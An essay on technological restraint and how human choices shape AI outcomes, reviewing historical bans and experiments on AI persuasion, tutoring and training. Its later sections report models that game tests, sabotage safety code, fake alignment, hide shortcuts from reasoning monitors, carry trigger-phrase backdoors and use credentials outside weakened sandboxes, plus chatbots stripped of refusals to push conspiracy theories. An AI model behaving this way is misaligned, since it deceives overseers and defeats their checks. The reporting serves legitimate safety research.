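Drago says the thesis is unfalsifiable, meaning no possible evidence could count against it. If a society fails to invent something useful, a determinist can reply that the society needed more time. If people give up a technology, the determinist can reply that its advantage can't have been decisive.

The charge is fair against the broad claim that useful technologies always arrive in the end, because the claim sets no date by which they must arrive. Merton's theory had a similar problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 passage in which he proposed that all discoveries, including those that only one person ever made, are "in principle multiples", a claim that no list of one-off discoveries could refute.

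Defenders of technological convergence can also protect their thesis by choosing which societies count. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas objects to dismissing counterexamples on the grounds that they come from societies that weren't "true" technological civilisations. If we call a society a civilisation only when it has certain technologies, all civilisations converge on those technologies by definition. A definition that required writing, for example, would exclude Cahokia, in North America, which developed a complex and powerful hierarchy without it. Surviving evidence may also exaggerate convergence. In the second century the Kushan Empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Pakistan, but lightning fires destroyed them completely, while stone monuments elsewhere still stand.

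The narrower claim about overwhelming advantages can be tested if someone estimates a technology's advantage before seeing whether people adopted it, and sets a time limit for adoption. Barnett and colleagues do neither. They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but say it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. That explanation is reasonable, but they don't say how many years of restraint would prove them wrong. If we allow 50 years, nuclear weapons are a proper test, because their power has been obvious since 1945 and dozens of technically capable states still don't have them.

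Three questions help to compare the main historical cases: whether a substitute existed, how large an advantage the technology gave, and whether others could check compliance. The first two are decisive in Barnett and colleagues' own theory. The third matters because, in the race models, agreements break down when a rival can cheat undetected.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

On 21 March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then spoke of possibly 25 during the 1970s, as Gard (2012) recalls in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counted only nine in its 2026 yearbook, and estimated that they held about 12,187 warheads in January of that year, down from around 70,000 at the peak in the 1980s. South Africa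 built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

Kennedy's forecast of up to 25 nuclear-armed states may have been too pessimistic, which would explain some of the gap between it and today's nine. He wanted a treaty to limit nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. But restraint also played a part, since several states, including Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, started work towards a bomb and then stopped.

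For many states, an ally's promise of nuclear protection was a partial substitute for having their own bomb. West Germany and Japan could rely on the United States. A bomb offered a large military advantage, but sanctions or an attack by a worried neighbour could do great harm. Compliance was fairly easy to check, because states need large plants to make the material and instruments can detect test explosions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

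Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody stopped the bomb from being built, and that the first states to get it have kept it. But people greatly limited its spread, and no state has used it in war since 1945. This restraint could still weaken. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that stockpiles for potential use grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year. DW (2026) reports SIPRI's finding that more governments are again turning to nuclear weapons for their defence.

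A ban on a technology can fail when nobody checks compliance, as happened with biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and possession, came into force in 1975 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and signed it, but secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

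Both superpowers had nuclear weapons as a substitute for biological weapons, whose military advantage was doubtful because they act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. Barnett and colleagues' theory would therefore predict easy restraint. The United States did give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union didn't. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later said that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. When nobody can check, fear of what the other side might have can keep a race going, even for a weapon of doubtful value.

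### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The treaty first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

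A country that kept using CFCs would have gained only slightly cheaper refrigerators and foam. The Montreal Protocol reduced that advantage by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Scientists could check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected new emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

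Chemical companies had stopped much of their early research on CFC substitutes because they saw little demand, and resumed it as regulation approached. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, manufacturers did not yet have good substitutes for every use. The restrictions created a market for them. The decision to restrict CFCs therefore helped create the substitutes, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat the presence of a substitute as a given that determines whether restraint can work.

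### Solar power

Governments can also change a technology's path by making an alternative cheaper. Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than 40 cents by 2019. For much of that time they couldn't compete with coal, but Japan and Germany supported them anyway. A German law of 2000 guaranteed producers of solar power a fixed price for 20 years. China later built solar factories on a very large scale.

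Subsidies worked so well because early purchases lowered the price for later buyers. Products tend to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, a pattern called the learning curve. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 20% each time total production to date doubled. At that rate, ten doublings multiply total production by 1,024 and reduce the price to about 11% of its original level.

Drago calls this one of the clearest cases of differential technological development, which means speeding up the safer alternative. Drago overstates the result by saying renewables produce close to half of all electricity, when their world share was about a third in 2025. But solar power, once expensive and little used, is now one of the cheapest sources of electricity.

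Even if cheap solar power was coming anyway, as a determinist could say, a delay of 20 years would have meant 20 more years of building coal plants. Unlike a ban, the subsidies also didn't need rivals to comply. A country that refused to subsidise solar panels could still buy the cheaper ones, and often did. That makes it easier to redirect technology than to restrain it when a good alternative exists, though coal hasn't disappeared.

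### Human cloning and gene editing

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned the cloning of people, and nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys, after transferring embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. That low success rate shows why trying to clone people would be dangerous.

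The restraint on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, has been breached more clearly. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Most people who want a healthy child have substitutes, such as fertility treatment with embryo screening. Even a country that wanted to breed gifted scientists would have to wait decades for them to grow up. Outsiders can't easily see what happens in a private clinic, but scientists who want credit tend to reveal what they have done. This fits Barnett and colleagues' explanation that restraint is easy when the advantages are slow to arrive. The delay has also given researchers a generation to learn about the risks,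 which is useful even if somebody eventually goes ahead.

### Encryption

The determinists' best example is strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s the United States treated it as a munition and restricted its export. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Supporters also published the program's source code as a book, since printed text had stronger legal protection, and people overseas scanned it into computers.

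In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while giving officials a way to read them. Few people wanted it, a researcher found a serious flaw in 1994, and the government soon gave up. Barnett and colleagues say the controls collapsed within five years. This is about right for Clipper, but the main export restrictions on encryption lasted until January 2000.

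None of the three conditions favoured restraint. Weak encryption was a poor substitute, online banking and shopping needed the strong kind, and nobody could stop people from copying a small file. The controls failed, but they made the internet less safe for years after their repeal. To comply with them, American companies had built deliberately weak encryption into products for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

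### Temptations that people resisted

The research group AI Impacts has looked for more cases of restraint. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. A longer list of cases the group had not investigated includes CFCs, human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon.

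In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion, and that challenge trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines more than a month sooner. Yet scientists and activists prevented most geoengineering experiments, and ethics boards made challenge trials rare. Part of the reason is that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

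These cases show that norms and regulation can hold back technologies that would greatly benefit society, but not necessarily ones that would be very profitable to their developers. Most of the gain from a cooler climate would go to people other than those who cooled it, and a vaccine maker may not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts considers this the best reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Norms can also break quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal challenged the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

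Holding back a technology can also be a mistake. AI Impacts estimates that some countries' limits on nuclear power have caused thousands of deaths a year, and that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

We also cannot estimate how often restraint succeeds from cases chosen by their outcome. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects examples in which somebody held back from a valuable technology, while Barnett and colleagues mainly chose bans that failed. The six cases above have the same defect, because historians remember dramatic successes and failures better than technologies that researchers quietly abandoned. Secret programmes may also make some successes look better than they are, as the Soviet one did for years. A fair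 estimate would start with every serious attempt to restrict or redirect a technology in some period, however it ended.

### Where AI fits

The table sets out the six cases by the three questions.

| Technology | Substitute | Advantage to a user | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Partial: allies' protection | Large | Fairly good | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Yes, for nuclear powers | Doubtful | Very poor | Soviet Union cheated for years |
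| CFCs | Yes, once firms developed them | Small | Good | Almost complete phase-out |
| Cloning and heritable editing | Yes, for most parents | Small and slow | Partial | Few known attempts |
| Solar power | Fossil fuels | Small at first | Not needed | Much cheaper and widespread |
| Strong encryption | Poor | Large | Very poor | Controls failed |

Advanced AI has few close substitutes for people who want a system that can do almost any job. The advantage of having it could be large and come quickly, and companies can turn much of that advantage into profit, which they couldn't do with geoengineering. On these two questions AI looks more like nuclear weapons or encryption than like CFCs, and Barnett and colleagues are right to expect strong pressure to build it.

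How easily restraint can be checked depends on the stage of development. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, and governments already restrict their export. But as AI Impacts points out, inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anybody can copy them, much as people copied PGP. The best chance of restraint is therefore before release, while a few companies hold the models.

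Restricting AI as successfully as nuclear weapons might not be enough. The world has survived with nine nuclear-armed states, and the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, limiting the number of developers to nine would protect us much less. But if the main risks come from how many people use AI and for what, partial restraint would help in proportion to how much it reduced risky use.

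Drago would rather repeat the success of solar power by making AI that assists people competitive with AI that replaces them. The proposals include personal AI systems that serve only their user, cheap models that small businesses can run themselves, and powerful systems for narrow tasks such as predicting protein shapes. Assistive tools might have more customers than systems that replace whole workforces, and more customers would help their makers learn faster.

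Barnett and colleagues' room-cleaning example shows the difficulty. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and a better machine lets them clean four rooms in that time instead of one, so that labour costs $5 a room. If a robot can do the job for $3, the cleaner must finish nearly seven rooms an hour to match it, even if the cleaner's machine is free. Whenever the robot gets cheaper, the cleaner must work faster still. Solar power did not face this problem, because its electricity was as useful as coal's and its price could keep falling. Assistive AI therefore has its best chance in work where human judgement adds something that customers will pay for, or where the law requires a person to decide.

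Drago expects the market for assistive tools to be strongest while ordinary people still earn wages to spend on them. If automation comes before these tools, many of those customers may no longer have the money.

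## Experiments that keep the model and change how it is used

Historical cases differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the result. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups the same AI system and varying only one human decision. A clear difference in results must then come from that decision.

In the notation used earlier, such a trial estimates V(k, a₁) − V(k, a₂), the difference in outcome between two choices at the same capability. The full range R(k) is at least that large, because other choices could turn out better or worse than the two tested. Trials are therefore the most direct test of the dependence claim, but only for outcomes that researchers can measure within minutes or weeks. Most large trials concern persuasion or learning.

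### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants rated the theory again afterward. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false.

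The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to almost never refuse requests. The instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Changing one instruction to the same model therefore made a difference of almost 26 points. Changes of at least 40 points were more common in the helpful direction, occurring in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it.

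In the second study, the researchers gave the same instructions to the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's usual safeguards in place. The results barely changed, and the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. A model's safeguards therefore may not cover a particular harm.

In the third study, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed about the same. The fourth study restored the original instructions and randomly assigned people to one of four leading models of the time. The table shows the average change in belief for every model except GPT-5.2, which behaved differently.

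| Model and instructions | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, usual safeguards | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The accuracy instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not promote the theory as instructed. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points. When it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the ordinary GPT-4o in the second study. The share of its supporting claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%. Most of the remaining deception was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, so checking each claim separately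 won't catch it. For example, a chatbot can mention a real government cover-up and leave the listener to assume that another one happened.

The comparison between the second and third studies has a weakness because the researchers randomly assigned which side the chatbot took within each study, but not which study each person joined. People in the third study were about 11 years younger on average, and the researchers call its results exploratory because they did not register a separate plan for it in advance. Age didn't predict how much people's views changed, so the comparison is probably sound. The comparison within the third study is stronger, and the helpful effect there was more than twice as large as the harmful one.

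GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to. It argued against the theory in most of the others and refused outright in some. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for the theory. The other three models complied at least 88% of the time. Since they were also among the most advanced models available, Costello and his co-authors conclude that this protection isn't automatic and developers have to design it. This comparison varies the model as well as the choice, so it isolates the effect of the choice less well than the others do.

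In the table, Claude, Gemini and Grok moved people further than GPT-4o in both directions, and the gap between the helpful and harmful versions grew from about 25 points to about 40. We would expect this if capability amplified both benefits and harms. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers recruited participants separately for each study and the newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation.

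The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the first study, people who had heard the case for their theory read a warning that the AI might have misled them. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. But few people outside a laboratory will get a personal correction minutes after a chatbot has misled them.

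In the fourth study, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. The case for the theory had much less effect. With Claude and Grok, the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by about 9 points, which could be chance, and with Gemini there was no reliable change. People seem to be more cautious about repeating a doubtful claim in public than about believing it.

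For ethical reasons, nobody published these posts, so real behaviour might differ. The trials also left out firm believers and firm sceptics, who may be harder to persuade. None of the four studies had a group that skipped the persuasive conversation. Costello and his co-authors relied instead on earlier experiments, in which people who discussed an unrelated topic with an AI hardly changed their beliefs.

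### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared how much persuasion depends on choices about a model and how much on its size. They had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and measured how much people's agreement with a statement changed compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

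Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training was associated with an extra 1.6 percentage points of persuasion. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although the researchers believe they were the same size and differed only in post-training. On the researchers' trend line, gaining 3.5 points from scale alone would take roughly 160 times as much computing power.

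Less expensive methods also made models more persuasive. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

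The more persuasive methods also made the models less accurate. When instructed to focus on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was right in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all instructions, the share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower for this version than for the older one. The most persuasive conversations contained many claims, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong.

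The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large version of Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A designer might therefore be able to remove many of the errors and keep most of the persuasion. This is consistent with Costello's results. Both sides of an ordinary political question can find true facts to support them, but someone promoting a false conspiracy theory is much less persuasive when limited to accurate claims.

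These results are consistent with the amplification claim. Persuading people is a task, so post-training that makes a model better at it raises the model's capability, even if its size doesn't change. But the results do show that size is a poor measure of how persuasive a model is. They also give an example of developers' choices cancelling out the accuracy gained from size. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. But in one of the studies, GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the experiment, got more than 30% of its claims wrong, about the same share as the small Llama.

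Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far participants moved towards whichever position the chatbot was assigned, so their figures measure persuasive power, not benefit or harm. A health service could use that power to encourage vaccination, and a fraudster to sell a fake cure. Participants were also paid and knew they were in a study. It is doubtful whether many people would choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot at home.

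### Two versions of a maths tutor

People who use AI for a good purpose, such as learning, may still end up worse off. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam on similar problems without help.

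The classes fell into three groups that differed only during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with longer instructions. The instructions were to give hints but never the full solution, and they included the correct answer to each problem and common student mistakes. The table gives average scores out of 100, calculated from the estimates in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

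| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had only textbooks.

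Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain version as a crutch. The most common message was some form of "What is the answer?", and students seem to have copied the answers without taking in the reasoning, right or wrong. GPT-4 answered correctly only 51% of the time, but its errors don't seem to have misled students on the exam. When it made a reasoning mistake on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but no worse on the matching exam question.

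If so, a more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers' estimates imply that on problems GPT-4 always got right, the plain version raised practice scores by about 36 points out of 100 but did not raise exam scores. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which makes copying from them more rewarding. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies of university students, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used the more capable ChatGPT-4. There is little sign so far that a better model by itself widens the range of learning outcomes.

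Students also misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. People are unlikely to demand a better product if they can't tell that the one they have is harming them.

The trial can't show which part of GPT Tutor's instructions mattered, because the researchers added the hints and the teachers' solutions at the same time. Teachers also had to write material for every problem, and a company selling to millions of students may not want to pay for that work.

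### Later trials of AI and learning

Not all later experiments found that plain chatbots harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ordinary ChatGPT and others could not use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 63%, compared with 56% for the rest. A week later, they were still 5 percentage points ahead. More of the students allowed AI had cheated on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most about a third of the initial gain.

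The way students used ChatGPT may explain why this result differs from the Turkish one. Most of the American students asked it to explain ideas, and those who did kept their gains in test scores. Students who had it do the writing produced better essays on the day but lost that advantage a week later. The students chose how to use it, though, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The task also differed. A student can copy the answer to a maths problem without learning anything, whereas reading an explanation of gene editing is already part of learning about it.

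Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, a small to moderate gain, but the plain version in the Turkish school lowered them by 0.19. Losses tended to occur where AI could do the practice for the learner. Scores rose by 0.21 to 0.26 in two trials, in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where teachers guided the use of a chatbot. The Sierra Leone trial covered 48 mathematics classrooms and lasted eight weeks, so it was longer and closer to ordinary schooling than most of the others.

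Safeguards can also fail, or even backfire. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) expected students to learn more if they had to read a textbook for ten minutes before an AI tutor became available. But in their experiment with 334 students in Berlin, those who could use the tutor from the start outperformed those who had to wait by 0.21 standard deviations. A gap that large would appear about 7% of the time by chance alone, so the result is not firm, but it doesn't support the prediction that waiting would help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises another trial, by Franco and colleagues, in which neither unrestricted nor guided AI made a reliable difference to exam scores.

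A carefully designed AI tutor may now help students learn, rather than merely avoid harming them. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent gains. However, the study left out sessions in which people made little effort or answered very quickly, and those people may be the most likely to use a chatbot to avoid doing the work themselves.

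Together, the trials support the claim that AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it, since similar models produced effects ranging from clear harm to a useful gain. They give less support to the idea that designers know in advance which choices will help.

### Markets, time and determined misuse

In all these trials, researchers chose the instructions and could keep everyone to them. A company has to sell its product, and users may prefer a version that is worse for them. *The Answer Machine*, a blog post, describes a trial by Li, Liu and Ye with 583 students on analytics courses. According to the post, ordinary ChatGPT lowered exam scores by about 4 points compared with a search engine, while a version that withheld final answers raised them by about 9. Students rated the second version more useful but used the ordinary one 13% more often. These figures are second-hand, and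 the post gets the researchers' names wrong in places, so the figures need confirming. If they are right, a company that judged its product by usage would pick the version that lowered scores.

The evidence on persuasion is less clear about what users reward. In Costello's first study, people rated the chatbot's arguments higher when it promoted their theory, and their trust in AI rose more. But across all four studies, in conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, it got better ratings when it argued against the theory. Neither finding shows how a company would steer its AI when a competitor offers the more popular product, because the researchers made that choice in these experiments.

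The trials are also short. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted some participants after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used large language models to argue against conspiracy theories about two recent events, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in a group that discussed something else. Two months after the first event, participants were less suspicious about a second attempt on Trump's life. A month after the Kirk killing, the conversations had not reliably changed beliefs about a later attack on a church, though general belief in conspiracies was slightly lower.

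Months or years of daily use could have quite different effects. Students might learn to ask better questions, or lose the habit of working things out. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied ten years of records from people learning mathematics and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time they spent on problems and the lasting knowledge they gained. The records cover a much longer period than any of the trials, but nobody assigned the learners to use AI or not. Other changes in those years, including Covid-19's disruption of schools, also make the cause harder to establish.

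Finally, the safeguards in these experiments work only while somebody keeps them in place. Costello and his co-authors present the accuracy instruction as a proof of concept and don't expect it to stop a determined person. Anyone who writes a chatbot's instructions can leave it out. For the first study, FAR.AI had trained away nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals. People can also adapt a downloadable model for persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with the small Llama, although they picked its replies using a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service.

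## Experiments on how training decisions change a model's conduct

The persuasion and tutoring trials varied the instructions given to a finished model. Developers make other choices earlier, when they decide which examples a model learns from and which outputs to reward. Researchers can also test these choices by training copies of one model differently and comparing how the copies behave.

### Insecure code and wider misconduct

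In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some in favour of AI ruling over people. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. The researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow task made the model behave badly on many others.

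In another version, the replies still contained insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. This model also learned to write insecure code, yet it almost never behaved badly elsewhere. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that training on secure code didn't lead to bad conduct elsewhere either, and that the effect of insecure code was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models.

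A plausible explanation is that training strengthens whatever general pattern best fits the examples. Giving unsafe code to an unsuspecting user fits a pattern of bad behaviour, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it as an example doesn't. The two copies of GPT-4o had the same size and pre-training, so most of the difference in their behaviour came from a few words in the users' requests.

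The researchers picked questions likely to bring out the problem, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. No company would knowingly train a product on these examples, but companies sometimes reward bad behaviour without meaning to.

### When a model learns to game its tests

During reinforcement learning, a model can pass the automatic check on its work without solving the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic studied its consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025).

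The researchers took a pre-trained model and gave it documents that described ways to game such checks. They then trained it on programming tasks that they knew a model could game, taken from Anthropic's real training process. The model learned to game them, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in other tests. For example, it pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

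They then added a short statement to the training prompt that gaming the check was acceptable in this case. The model still gamed the checks in more than 99% of attempts, but the spread of bad conduct to other tasks fell by 75–90%. As with the security class, the behaviour stayed almost the same, but the prompt described it differently. This technique, called inoculation prompting, takes almost no effort to apply, and Anthropic has since used a version of it to train Claude, its family of commercial models.

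Standard safety training worked less well. Anthropic's researchers trained the misbehaving model on the sort of conversations people have with a chatbot. It then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a company that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

Inoculation may have similar gaps. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind "contextual triggers", so that a model behaves well until something in its instructions or surroundings sets off the old behaviour. Betley and colleagues had already produced such a model on purpose by training it to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model behaved badly on other subjects only when that phrase was present. Good behaviour in tests after a remedy is therefore weaker evidence if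 the researchers tested only a few contexts.

### Google's misplaced penalty

Training choices can also have unwanted effects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026 alongside the model's release, describes one such mistake. Developers check a model's written reasoning for bad behaviour, often with the help of another AI system. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

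Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the run, words connected with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

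We can combine these figures if we treat the signs in the solutions as a rough count of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and left about 11 unmentioned. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and left about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as at the start.

The penalty had this effect because the model could avoid it in two ways. It could stop taking shortcuts, which meant solving harder problems honestly and sometimes failing, or it could keep taking them and leave them out of its reasoning, which lost it no reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward, whether or not the developers intended it.

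Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. There, the model mentioned shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any commercial model, so its exact percentages may not hold for larger runs. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

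These experiments are strong evidence that AI outcomes depend on human choices, since training decisions that looked minor changed models' conduct a great deal. They give less support to the claim that developers can steer those outcomes. Google's engineers had full control of the training run and wanted fewer shortcuts, but they got more, and the shortcuts were harder to detect. To steer a model, a company needs to know what its choices will do as well as have the power to make them.

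### Better conduct in newer Claude models

Anthropic's results from November 2026 suggest that companies can improve the models they sell, a question that small experiments leave open. The company ran its models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI system away from the rest of a computer. It weakened the sandbox on purpose to see whether the models would use passwords, other credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement.

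However, Mythos 5.2 is also more capable than Mythos 5. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, judged it "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1, which came out between the two, on tasks whose results a computer can check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Both capability and training changed between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It does show that a more capable model need not break out of its sandbox more often.

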